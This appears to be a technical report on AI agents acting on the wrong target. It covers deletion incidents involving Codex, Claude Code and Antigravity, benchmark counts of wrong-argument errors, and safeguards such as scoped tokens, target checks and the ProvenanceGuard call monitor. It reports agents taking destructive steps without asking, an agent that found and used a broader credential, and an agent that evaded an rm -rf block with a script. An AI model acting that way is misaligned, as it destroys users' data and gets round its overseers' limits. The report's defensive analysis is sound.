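The last line deletes a disposable folder if all three lines run in the same shell. But if the agent runs that line in a fresh shell, `$HOME` has its usual value again, and the command deletes the user's documents.

The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox, which limits the files its commands can change. OpenAI called them extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but gave no rate. The article adds that OpenAI's documentation describes the model taking destructive steps instead of asking, and that instructions to be persistent make this worse.

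it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* also quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database. Production databases aren't usually kept in a developer's home folder, so the `$HOME` explanation may not cover his case.

In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to tidy up temporary folders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home folder, and the script did refuse. The test then cleaned up after itself by deleting the folder named in a variable, which still held the path of the home folder. Guillemot stopped the deletion too late, but recovered most of his work from other sources. Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch to an older model contributed, but this is a guess, because nobody ran the same test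 with the newer model.

In two other cases, the command itself contained the wrong path. A user who gave his name as Tassos M asked Google's coding tool Antigravity for help with a program to sort his photographs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that the tool tried to clear the project's cache and ran this:

```
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

The command deletes the whole D: drive, including subfolders (`/s`), without asking for confirmation (`/q`). A program that joins `d:\` to a folder name would produce this command if the name were empty, though there are other possible causes. Tassos told The Register, in an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he wasn't a developer and knew only a little web programming, so he would have had difficulty spotting the mistake.

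Willison (2025) reports that in late 2025 Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and erased most of a user's Mac. The first three names are folders inside the working directory, but the shell expands `~/` to the user's home folder wherever the command runs.

Links between folders can lead an agent to the wrong files even when it writes the path correctly. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. When Claude Code cleaned out the folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 working files. The account relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the figures are hard to check, but junctions do work this way.

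These cases show how a call can go wrong when its target is unstated, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people post about disasters and seldom about the many clean-ups that go as planned.

### Naming the whole target

An agent can write the missing part of the target into each command:

| Short form | Where the rest comes from | Fuller form |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r build` | Working directory | `rm -r /home/ana/shop-copy/build` |
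| `git push --force` | Checked-out branch | `git push --force origin kettle-page` |
| `aws lambda delete-function --function-name send-receipts` | Signed-in account and default region | The same command with `--profile staging --region eu-west-1` |

The fuller forms still refer to the same target if someone changes folder or switches branch, and they leave a log that a reviewer can follow. They are longer, so the model has more to copy correctly. The third form also depends on a local setting, since `staging` is only that machine's label for a set of credentials. If someone has saved the live account's credentials under that label, the command deletes the live function.

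PocketOS's agent did name its target completely, since a volume ID identifies one volume. What the request left out was the environment in which the agent believed that volume to be. A safer request would include it:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...", environment: "staging")
```

Railway could then look up where the volume was in use and refuse the request if production was using it, even if another environment was using it too. Like a check digit, the second argument lets a program detect a contradiction, though the server doesn't need it to find the volume. It wouldn't help an agent that wrongly believed it should be working in production, because the two arguments would agree.

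This is compatible with OpenAI's advice that the application should supply any value it already knows, because the application can fix the environment for the whole session and also show it in every tool result. The model then can't choose the wrong environment, and each result reminds it which one it is working in.

`terraform destroy` needs a different fix because it acts on everything listed in a state file. The developer can give each project its own folder and state file, so that no state file lists resources from both. Grigorev has now done this for his new project, as Claude had originally suggested.

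### Credentials that reach one environment

A token that works only in staging can't delete a production volume, even if the agent has misidentified the volume. On Railway, an account token gives access to everything its owner can use, a workspace token to one team's projects, and a project token to a single project or just one environment within it. The token in the PocketOS case was an account token.

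Giving the agent a narrow token wouldn't have been enough, because the agent searched for and found a different one. The limit has to cover every credential the agent can read, including saved sign-ins and those in old configuration files. In practice, the agent has to run on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that holds only staging credentials.

Limiting a token to one environment can also fail to prevent damage. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, which a company usually needs for a live service. A token restricted to production would have suited that job, and it could still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens by where they give access, and only a further kind, for outside applications, by what they permit. If Railway's description is accurate, Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment,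 but he had a point about limiting them by operation.

Railway recommends that agents connect through a dedicated server instead. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the tokens expire quickly and are never stored on disk. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent with access to two projects can still use a permitted tool on the wrong one. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

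Grigorev also prefers to restrict an agent's access rather than its commands. He mentions a post about an agent that was blocked from running `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script that deleted the same files. He would give a larger team separate cloud accounts for development and production. For himself, he kept a single account to avoid the extra work, and added deletion protection and a nightly backup stored apart from the database. These measures make some deletions fail and the rest easier to recover from, but a command can still reach the wrong target.

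On a personal computer, a sandbox limits an agent's access the way a narrow token does elsewhere. If Codex can change files only in the project folder, a command that uses the wrong `$HOME` produces an error instead of deleting the user's documents. But some legitimate tasks need files outside the folder, which is presumably why people turn the sandbox off.

### Showing the resolved target before acting

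A program can also show what a command would act on before running it. `git branch --show-current` prints the checked-out branch, `aws sts get-caller-identity` prints the signed-in account, and `terraform plan -destroy` lists every resource that a destroy would remove. If Grigorev's agent had run `terraform plan -destroy` after unpacking the archive, the list would have included the production database.

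The environment can change between the check and the action, so the two need to be tied together. In the Hacker News discussion of PocketOS, copied on a site run by Brian Lovin, a developer called falcor84 describes an API that does this:

1. The program asks to delete something.
2. The server deletes nothing. It replies with a list of what it would delete and a random token.
3. The program repeats the request with the token.
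4. The server carries out that deletion and no other. If the resources have changed since step 2, the program has to start again.

Similarly, a Terraform user can save a plan to a file and apply it later, and Terraform rejects the plan if the state has changed since it was saved. If Claude had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it unpacked the archive, applying that plan afterwards would have failed.

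Another commenter on the same page points out that nobody knows how the PocketOS agent would have responded to such a list. An agent that wants to clear an obstacle may send the token back without using the list at all, and showing the list to a person instead raises the separate problem of whether people read approval prompts. For clean-up commands, a fixed rule can do the reading:

```
target=$(realpath -- "$dir")
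case "$target" in
  /tmp/agent-*) rm -rf -- "$target" ;;
  *) echo "Refusing to delete: $target" ;;
esac
```

The first line converts the value of `dir` to a full path and follows any link to its real location. The script deletes the folder only if that path begins with `/tmp/agent-`, and otherwise prints the path. The home folder, the root of a drive and an empty variable would all fail the test. The check and the deletion use the same stored path, so a later change to `$HOME` can't change which folder is deleted. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report from The Decoder, says that Codex now checks the target of every deletion command before running it, but doesn't explain how.

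The rule works because temporary folders have a predictable location. It checks only the outer folder, so it would miss junctions inside that folder on a system whose deletion command follows them. It also doesn't help when the right and wrong targets are in the same location, such as two agents' folders that both begin with `/tmp/agent-`. In those cases, the script needs a record of which folder it created.

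## How often tool-use benchmarks record wrong targets

Benchmarks should be a better guide to how often agents act on the wrong target than published accidents, because they contain many tasks whose right answers are fixed in advance. However, most publish a count of wrong arguments, and an argument can be wrong without pointing at the wrong entity. Whether a benchmark can distinguish wrong targets from other wrong arguments depends on how it scores a run. Some benchmarks compare the agent's call with a gold call, the call marked as correct. Others compare the database after the run with its correct final state.

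### Comparing calls

If the task is "email Alex about the launch", the gold (correct) call is `send_email` with Alex Chen's address and the message text. A program splits the agent's call into its tool name and arguments and checks each against the gold call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores its single-turn tasks this way. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check on other benchmarks, requiring the agent's whole sequence of calls to match the gold sequence exactly.

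Partial credit is also possible. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, needed a grade between 0 and 1 for the calls from which they trained a judge of tool use. Their rule gives 0 if the agent makes the wrong number of calls or repeats one. Otherwise it compares each gold call with the agent's call to the same tool:

score = (arguments with the same name and value) / (all argument names in either call)

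Capital letters make no difference. For the email to Chen, the rule gives these scores:

| Agent's call | Arguments that match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To Alex Chen, "The launch has moved to Thursday." | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| To Alex Kumar, with the same text | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| To Alex Chen, "The launch is now on Thursday." | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |

Exact matching gives zero both to a message sent to the wrong person and to one that is harmlessly reworded. If a benchmark instead gives equal credit for each correct argument, a booking call with ten arguments would score 0.9 when only the customer is wrong.

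Comparing the agent's call with the gold call locates the error, since it shows that the `to` values differ. If the benchmark's compilers had also labelled `to` as an identifier, they could count wrong-entity calls with little extra work. But different strings can refer to the same entity, because one recipient may have two addresses. Identical calls can also act on different targets. For example, `rm -r build` matches the gold call whichever folder the agent runs it in, so comparing text can't detect a wrong target when the target depends on where the call runs.

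### Comparing databases

Suppose the customer wants a refund for the kettle, order 1042. In the expected final state, 1042 is refunded and nothing else has changed. If the agent refunds the toaster, order 1043, instead, the final state differs in two ways: 1042 has no refund and 1043 has one. Together, these differences show a wrong-entity error, however the agent arrived at it. The method also accepts any route to the right result, such as looking up the order by name, date or email address.

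A success rate records only whether the final state matches the expected one. Refunding the wrong item therefore counts the same as refunding nothing, although only the wrong refund has to be undone. The comparison also misses mistakes that change no record, such as opening another customer's file and reading out her address. It can also miss a mistake that the agent reverses, because an agent that refunds the wrong item, notices and cancels the refund may still end in the expected state. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by scoring the agent's first relevant decision, because the user in its tests is offline and couldn't have corrected that decision.

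A database snapshot may also leave things out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found this in their own method for comparing databases in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. At first it skipped large tables, so every shopping cart appeared unchanged. They also labelled seven runs harmless because the snapshots showed no difference, although the agents had written to tables the snapshots didn't cover. They add that, according to another study, the τ²-bench scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

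The Berkeley leaderboard scores its multi-turn tasks by checking state and the tools' responses. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, scored 89.3% on one group of single-turn tasks and 38.3% on the multi-turn ones. Because the tasks differ as well as the scoring, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. It does mean a high score on single calls is poor evidence of how a model will perform in a long support session.

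### What the 2024 benchmarks counted

Some of the first office benchmarks recorded wrong recipients. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gave agents tasks involving email, calendars and customer records, and compared the resulting state with the expected one. GPT-4 did best, completing 43% of the tasks. The errors included emails to the wrong person.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, sorted GPT-4o's failed runs in a simulated shop. A little over half involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer, and about a quarter involved a wrong decision under the shop's rules. In the rest, the agent handled only part of the request. The first group does not separate wrong orders from other wrong arguments, such as the wrong payment method. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) listed seven types of tool-use error, and picking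 the wrong order would fall under "incorrect argument value" with every other bad value.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to naming the problem. One of its ten failure modes is calling a tool with incomplete information, such as emailing "John" when several contacts have that name. Another is choosing badly among options that a tool has returned, such as picking an unsafe pharmacy. The benchmark labels each of its 2,000 test cases with the failures it is expected to provoke. None of the 16 agents tested reached a safety score of 60%, but that score also covers failures other than wrong targets, such as switching off fire alarms or writing harmful text.

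All these models are at least two years old. Their successors make fewer mistakes on the same kinds of task, and the newer studies sort the mistakes into narrower categories.

### Wrong values in single calls

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench to test reward models, which score the output of other models. It contains 1,500 user requests from the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks, each with a correct call and a wrong one. The wrong calls came from 25 models of very different sizes, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. They divide like this:

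| Error | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong value for a parameter | 650 |
| Wrong tool | 403 |
| Too many or too few calls | 245 |
| Optional parameter left out | 78 |
| Required parameter left out | 45 |
| Value of the wrong type | 43 |
| Parameter that the tool doesn't have | 21 |
| Output in the wrong format | 15 |

Wrong values make up 43% of these calls. Agarwal and colleagues discarded every correct call and then kept one wrong call per request, so this figure is not any model's error rate. Models that fail often also contributed more calls to the pool that Agarwal's team sampled.

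The 43% is an upper limit on wrong entities within that category, and the true figure is probably well below it. In the example Agarwal and colleagues give, the model sets `player_count` to 5 when the user wanted 6, which is a wrong quantity in a call that could still concern the right game. The requests are also single-turn, so the model has no earlier search results listing several orders and few chances to copy a number from the wrong row.

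Other rows of the table may include some wrong-entity errors. A missing optional parameter is usually harmless, but if the parameter is `account` or `region`, the tool uses a default and may act in the wrong account or region.

Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, give error rates for agents on business software. They took 88 functions from a ticketing system, a business-data service and a sales tool, and generated test calls for them. A language model then turned each call into a request in ordinary English, so the gold call existed before the request did. They kept 629 requests that reproduced the call accurately and ran two agents on them:

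| Share of test cases with the error | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong value | 18% | 44% |
| Wrong type | 20% | 45% |
| Missing parameter | 9% | 19% |
| No error of any kind | 53% | 35% |

One test case can count in several rows. The two agents rarely chose the wrong tool. The 44% category includes more than calls with the wrong customer or ticket. In one call, the model received "john doe" and wrote "John Doe", which probably still finds the right person. In another, the sort order was "DESC order" instead of "DESC".

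Bandlamudi and colleagues also tried adding a sample input to each tool's description. On 134 ticketing requests, this cut Mistral-Large's wrong values from 33% of cases to 7%. Most of the errors that disappeared were probably errors of form, since a sample input shows what a value should look like but not which customer the user has in mind.

In the study's example of the improvement, the request gives the requester's address as `hy@wd.net`, but the improved call contains `hy@wdy.net`. This may be a misprint. If the model wrote it, the ticket belongs to a different requester, even though the study presents the call as repaired.

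The agents also made more errors when requests were worded more naturally. Among requests that reproduced the call accurately, they got a value wrong in 8% of the least natural ones, which just listed the parameters, and in 31% of the most natural. Users don't talk in lists of parameters, so a test made of such lists will understate the problem.

### Wrong records in business software

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still act on wrong records. In its simulated company, eleven agents share the work of six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's tools, so the agents have to pass requests to one another. Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing records, such as IT incidents, HR cases and calendar entries. The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 59% of those 200 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 44% and GPT-5.4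 completed 33.5%.

The scoring combines both methods. For each agent, three language models read the reference steps, the agent's actual steps and the changes in the databases, and then vote on whether it did its part. Yu and colleagues went through failed runs in which the agent had reached the right family of tools, and they describe five common mistakes:

- **Wrong option.** The task asks for a software incident, and the record ends up in the default category, "inquiry-help".
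- **Wrong relationship.** The agent links a help article to an incident as "suggested" when the task says "applied".
- **Wrong target object.** The agent creates a new incident instead of updating the existing one.
- **Wrong assignee.** The agent gives an HR case to the wrong person.
- **Wrong status or task type.** A task is saved as "draft" instead of "ready".

Of the five mistakes Yu and colleagues describe, only a wrong target object and a wrong assignee concern which entity the call acts on. Their benchmark separates these from other mistakes more clearly than any other here, but they illustrate the five mistakes with cases and don't count them.

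Even the two entity categories mix failed calls with wrong-referent errors. In one assignment failure, the model invented a user ID for Helen Zhou and the database didn't change, so the call failed. In another, the model assigned the HR case to the wrong person.

The wrong-object cases are harder to classify. One task told the agent to update incident INC_051. The agent entered that identifier in a tool that searches by incident number, which is a different field, and found nothing. It concluded that the incident didn't exist and created a new one, INC_101. Creating an incident instead of updating one is a wrong-tool error, so Babu and Indukuri's definition wouldn't count it. But agents later in the chain then linked the help article to INC_101 and carried on with the task, using the right tools on the wrong incident. The failed lookup led to both kinds of error, and the benchmark recorded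 a single failed task.

An agent can also misread a reference and fail without touching a wrong record. In another task, the request named Alice Carter and Bob Davis and asked for an incident with "the former" as the caller. GPT-5.4 searched for a user called "Former Former", found nobody and stopped. The task's two later stages also counted as failures because the first had failed. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish this agent, which did no damage, from one that had logged the incident under Bob Davis.

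### Wrong first writes after a crash

Trofimov and Novikov looked for actual damage in recorded runs. Agents in AppWorld write blocks of code that may add an item to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the third step crashes, the first two have already taken effect. The agent sees an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again. In 13,988 recorded runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one call meant to change data, and the agent issued those calls again in 70.6% of these cases.

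They drew 200 such episodes at random, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones, ten models in all. Then they replayed each run and took three snapshots of the databases: before the failed block, after it, and at the end. The snapshots confirmed that part of the block had taken effect in 145 episodes, and in 143 of those the researchers could determine whether the recovery did harm. It did in 30:

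| What the recovery did | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Repeated something already done, such as placing an order again | 20 |
| Destroyed existing data unrelated to the task | 4 |
| Made a wrong change for the first time | 6 |

The share of harmful recoveries is 24.6% when weighted to represent the whole collection (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Without weighting, the six wrong first-time writes make up a fifth of the harmful recoveries and 4% of the 143.

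Any wrong-entity errors would be among those six, but not all six qualify. Some were orders for a product the task hadn't asked for. In at least one, the agent saved a new address with the text of a message as the street, which is an error in the record's content. The 20 repeats aren't wrong-entity errors either. If an agent orders a kettle twice, it has used the right tool and chosen the right product, but ordered one too many.

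Trofimov and Novikov also tried a rule that flags a repeated call after a crash. It flagged 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because it misses errors that don't repeat a call, such as a first order for the wrong product.

The sample provides little evidence about the strongest current models. One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 episodes and four of the six wrong first-time writes, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Luna and two other models together contributed only six episodes. Nearly all the confirmed cases also come from the shopping app, because the snapshots only partly covered email, files and payments, where a wrong recipient would do the most harm. A wrong first-time order may also have nothing to do with the crash, since the agent could have misread the task from the start.

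### When a wrong value isn't a wrong entity

Wu and colleagues open with a user who avoids crowded or loud events and has never told her agent so. An invitation to a crowded event arrives while she is offline, and the agent accepts it. She would have wanted it to decline. With a typical calendar tool, the two calls would be:

```
respond_to_invitation(event_id="E-204", response="accepted")
respond_to_invitation(event_id="E-204", response="declined")
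```

The event is the same in both calls, and only the decision differs. A benchmark that compares arguments would put the first call in the same "wrong values" category as a reply to the wrong event.

Unlike most others, Wu and colleagues' benchmark records this distinction. It contains 284 hidden preferences of this kind, each tied to one later decision and labeled with the part of the call it should determine. That part is the identifier of an object for 124 preferences (44%), the choice of tool for 59, and an option from a fixed list for most of the others. These figures describe how the researchers composed the test, so they don't show how agents' errors divide. They do show that benchmark designers can label each task this way with modest effort.

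Agents that gave a wrong identifier in that benchmark mostly lacked the information they needed. Giving them the relevant preference raised scores by 62 to 77 percentage points across eight models. An email to the wrong Alex is a different kind of error, in which the agent confuses two people it knows about.

Another approach is to sort values by origin, as *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did for three benchmarks to study models that check tool calls. A value may appear in recent text, appear only in an older or shortened part of the conversation, be a reformatted version of earlier text, be a default from the schema, or match no source. One example is the ID of a hire car, which appeared nearly 3,000 characters into an 8,560-character search result.

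Researchers collected wrong calls from 30 models on ComplexFuncBench, a test with several steps and long tool results. In 59 cases, the wrong value was a real string from the older or shortened part of the conversation. An agent would make this kind of error if it refunded the wrong order because that order's number appeared in an earlier list. The 59 cases may overcount or undercount wrong targets, because they can include wrong dates and prices as well as identifiers, and they leave out wrong values from recent text. But this classification would distinguish a neighbouring order number from "DESC order", which the usual error types don't.

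Counts of wrong values can therefore give too high a figure for wrong targets, because they include wrong quantities, options, formats and decisions. They can also give too low a figure, because they leave out a correct command run in the wrong folder, a default account that the agent never named, and every call after INC_101 replaced INC_051. HammerBench's single-turn pronoun scores don't count wrong values at all.

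### What each count allows

| Source | What it counts | Result | What it implies about entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (2024) | GPT-4o's failed runs in a shop, by cause | Over half had a wrong argument or wrong information | Wrong entities are an unknown part of that half |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safe behaviour in 2,000 test cases | No agent reached 60% | Shared names are one of many causes |
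| Agarwal and colleagues | Types of error in 1,500 wrong calls | 650 wrong values | At most 650 in that category, probably far fewer |
| Bandlamudi and colleagues | Test cases with each type of error | Wrong values in 18% and 44% | Many are errors of form |
| Yu and colleagues | Completed tasks, with failures described | Best model completed 59% of tasks that change records | Recent models do act on wrong records, at an unknown rate |
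| Trofimov and Novikov | Harm after a partly completed block | 6 wrong first-time writes in 143 episodes | At most 6 in that category, mostly from one small model |
| Wu and colleagues | Preferences that decide a later call | 124 of 284 decide an identifier | Describes the test, not the errors |
| Ma and colleagues | Wrong values, by where they came from | 59 from older or shortened text | Some are identifiers from earlier results |

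None of these figures is a wrong-entity rate, the share of runs in which the agent calls the right tool on the wrong entity. Babu and Indukuri measured a rate of 24% to 26% for agents that had to act without asking, but their test was small and built around this kind of error.

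## Automated checks on the target before a call runs

In live use there is no known correct call, so a check has to compare the agent's call with something else. A server can compare it with its own records, the results it has already returned, or a second description of the target that the agent sends with the identifier. Another model can also compare the call with the user's request, but this takes longer and introduces new errors.

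Take the kettle refund again, this time with identifiers that begin with the type of record:

| Identifier | What it belongs to |
|---|---|
| `ord_1042` | The kettle order, which is the right target |
| `ord_1043` | The same customer's toaster order |
| `ord_1017` | The previous customer's order |
| `inv_978` | The invoice for the kettle |
| `cus_88` | The customer |

### Existence and type

The weakest check looks up the identifier and refuses the call if no record has it:

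```
refund_order(order_id="ord_1099")   # refused: no such order
refund_order(order_id="ord_1017")   # accepted: the previous customer's order
```

This stops most miscopied identifiers if they are long and random, but few if the shop numbers its orders consecutively.

The prefixes allow a second check, on the type of record. The prefix `inv_` identifies `inv_978` as an invoice, so the server can refuse the call. The check can't catch a mix-up between `ord_1017` and `ord_1043`, because both are orders.

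Writing the prefix into the schema as a pattern may backfire. If a strict mode enforces the pattern while the model writes, a model about to write `inv_978` has to begin with `ord_` and might continue with 978. The server would then receive a well-formed order number with no sign of the mistake. It is safer to let the schema accept any string and have the server reject the wrong prefix.

### A trace to an earlier result

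A program can also search the session's log for the identifier and refuse the call if it isn't there. This tests the argument's provenance, the record of where its value came from. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* includes a condition of this kind:

∀(*p*, *v*) ∈ *a* ∃*e* ∈ *E*(*q*, *h*) : DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*)

Here *a* is the set of arguments *p* and their values *v* in the call, and *E*(*q*, *h*) is the evidence in the user's request *q* and the history of earlier calls *h*. Every value must derive from some piece of evidence *e*.

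If the model invents `ord_2210`, or writes `ord_1024` instead of `ord_1042`, the search finds nothing and the program refuses the call, even if those orders exist. But the toaster order passes, because `ord_1043` is in the customer's list of orders. The previous customer's order also passes, because the agent looked it up earlier in the session. The condition only requires the value to have a source, so it can miss a real identifier that belongs to the wrong record.

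*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, also distinguishes in general terms between a tool result that influences a decision and one that justifies it. Its scheme therefore labels a link "candidate" when a value merely flowed from a result into a later step, and doesn't count that link as support.

A value that can be traced to earlier text may still be wrong. On ComplexFuncBench, Ma and colleagues searched the earlier text for each value that an agent had put in a call or should have put there. Of the values found in recent text, 82% were correct, as were 83% of those found only in older or shortened text, so nearly a fifth of the values with an exact source were wrong. That share isn't an error rate for agents, because it depends on how the researchers mixed right and wrong calls. The values also include dates and places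 as well as identifiers.

To avoid refusing good calls, the search has to cover the whole log, because compaction may have removed the original result from the model's context, and it should accept identifiers that the user typed. It also has to match whole numbers, or 978 will seem to have a source in any result that contains 1978.

### A name as well as a number

The server can catch some wrong rows if the agent has to send the target's name along with its identifier:

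```
refund_order(order_id="ord_1043", item="Kettle")   # refused: this order is for a toaster
```

Suppose one order in 50 is for a kettle. If the model miscopies the order number and reaches another order at random, a check that the order is for a kettle has a 2% chance of letting the call through. Checking the customer's full name would make an accidental match even less likely.

The check catches a wrong target only when the name and number don't match. A model that has picked the wrong row may copy both values from it, sending `ord_1043` with "Toaster", and the check will pass. Similarly, a model that wrongly takes "Alex" to mean Alex Kumar will send Kumar's name with Kumar's address. The application can sometimes avoid this by taking the name from another source, such as a form where the customer picked the item to return. Putting `item` before `order_id` in the schema might also help,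 because the model would write "Kettle" before choosing a number, but this is an untested guess.

The server also has to decide how close a match must be. As with the refund script, a rule strict enough to reject a kettle descaler may also reject "Electric kettle". As with check digits, a refusal shouldn't include the value that would have passed.

### Payee names in bank transfers

Banks have run this check on a large scale. A British bank transfer goes to the account identified by its sort code (a six-digit number for the bank and branch) and account number, so one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger. Under Confirmation of Payee, the payer also enters the recipient's name, and the payer's bank checks it with the recipient's bank. The reply may be a match, a close match or no match. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October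 2025.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the name check in 2019, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports the check's effect on the mistakes it can prevent: wrong digits in the account number or sort code, completely wrong details, and wrong details supplied by the recipient. These mistakes began to fall as a share of all payments in the first quarter of 2020, when the first banks joined. They fell further as more joined, then levelled off at the end of the year.

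The timing is consistent with the check having had an effect, but the banks joined at different times during the pandemic, so there was no single date to compare before and after. Some banks also had incomplete data for the earlier months. The mistakes in question made up only about a quarter of all misdirected payments in late 2020.

The regulator gives several reasons why the number didn't fall further, and most of them apply to agents:

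- **Coverage.** In 10% to 15% of cases no check was possible, partly because some recipients' banks hadn't joined. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), it ordered about 400 more firms to join and expected the first group to raise coverage of the main instant-payment system from 92% to 99%.
- **Timing.** The check runs when someone adds a payee or changes the payee's details. A customer who picks the wrong name from her list of saved payees gets no warning.
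- **Override.** Some customers saw that the name didn't match and paid anyway.

An agent's server can check the name against the number on every call and refuse any mismatch. But a bank customer often knows the recipient's name from an invoice or from the person, while an agent may read the name and the number in the same row of a search result. If the agent picks the wrong row, the two will still match. The fall in misdirected payments therefore suggests that the check catches miscopied numbers, but it is weaker evidence that the check catches wrongly chosen ones.

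A more recent figure shows a 21% fall in the value of losses to scams in which victims approve the payment themselves. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) attributes that fall mainly to a rule that banks must reimburse victims and leaves Confirmation of Payee out of its scope, so the figure isn't evidence for the name check.

### An expected owner or version

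The agent or the application can also state something that should be true of the target. The server acts only if it is:

```
refund_order(order_id="ord_1017", customer="cus_88")    # refused: another customer's order
update_order(order_id="ord_1042", expected_version=7,
             status="cancelled")                        # refused if the order is now at version 8
```

The first call catches an order left over from the previous customer. This works best if the application fills in `customer` from the support session, so the model can't get it wrong. But `ord_1043` belongs to the same customer and would pass, so the server has to check the item as well as the owner to catch both mistakes.

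The second call catches a record that has changed since the agent read it. The server raises the version number with every change, and an agent with an old copy has to read the record again. Git has a similar option for replacing a branch on a shared server:

```
git push --force-with-lease=kettle-page:9f2c1ab origin kettle-page
```

The command replaces `kettle-page` only if its latest saved change is still `9f2c1ab`. If a colleague has added work since, the server refuses.

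Amazon's storage service has an option for the owner. Files there are kept in named "buckets", and if a company deletes a bucket, someone else can later take the name. This command fails unless the bucket belongs to the stated account:

```
aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-exports --key old.csv \
    --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
```

Checking owners and versions usually won't reveal that a program is connected to the wrong database, because a test copy of the shop has the same owners and versions. To catch that mistake, the call has to name the intended environment, as in the safer `volumeDelete` request for PocketOS.

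### Which checks catch which causes

| Check | Ambiguous words | Wrong identifier chosen | Miscopied identifier | Unstated environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record exists | No | No | Usually, if identifiers are random; seldom, if they are consecutive | Only if the record is missing there |
| The identifier is of the right type | No | Only if it is of another type | Only if the prefix is wrong | No, unless the prefix names the environment |
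| The value appears in an earlier result | No | No | Yes, unless it matches another value in the log | No |
| Identifier and name agree | No | Yes, if the name comes from a different source | Yes, unless the other record has the same name | No, if one environment is a copy of the other |
| The target has the expected owner or version | No | Only if the wrong record differs in that property | Only if the wrong record differs in that property | Only if the property is the environment |

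The first column is the same throughout because all five checks start from a target the agent has already chosen. Check digits and short aliases have the same limit. A check can detect that "Alex" also fits someone else only if it reads the request.

### Comparing the call with the request

ProvenanceGuard, the system presented in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, uses a language model for this. It intercepts each call and takes it through four steps:

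1. A program lets read-only calls through, using labels that the tools' developers supply, and holds any call that would change something.
2. A model judges whether the tool suits the step that the agent says it is carrying out.
3. A model separates arguments that should come from the context, such as a recipient, from those the agent composes, such as the text of a message. It looks for the source of each context argument and judges whether the completed call would accomplish the step.
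4. A model that hasn't seen the proposed call judges whether the context supports more than one action. If it does, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user.

Step 3 checks more than a plain trace does. If the agent's stated step is "refund the kettle", a model can notice that `ord_1043` is for a toaster. But if the stated step is "refund `ord_1043`", the call matches it even though the order is for a toaster. The researchers acknowledge that a call can match the agent's plan when the plan itself is wrong.

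Step 4 handles cases where the context fits more than one target. If the contacts include two people called Alex and nothing shows which one is meant, the context supports an email to either. Hiding the proposed call keeps the model from simply looking for reasons to justify it.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard on recorded runs from two benchmarks, with 11 models as the checker. They ran GPT-5 on Agent-SafetyBench tasks in which the agent lacks necessary information, and labelled the runs by hand. For WorkBench, the office benchmark, they used GPT-4's recorded runs and the benchmark's own answers. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the call was misaligned, and also tried putting the whole procedure into a single prompt.

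| | Direct question | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, incomplete requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Good runs stopped, incomplete requests (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, office tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The largest gain is on incomplete requests, which the fourth step was designed to catch. The office tasks are closer to ordinary wrong-target errors, although their 62 bad runs also include wrong tools and other wrong values. ProvenanceGuard misses nearly one in five of these bad runs. Stopping a successful office run isn't always a mistake, because some of the requests are ambiguous and GPT-4 may have guessed correctly.

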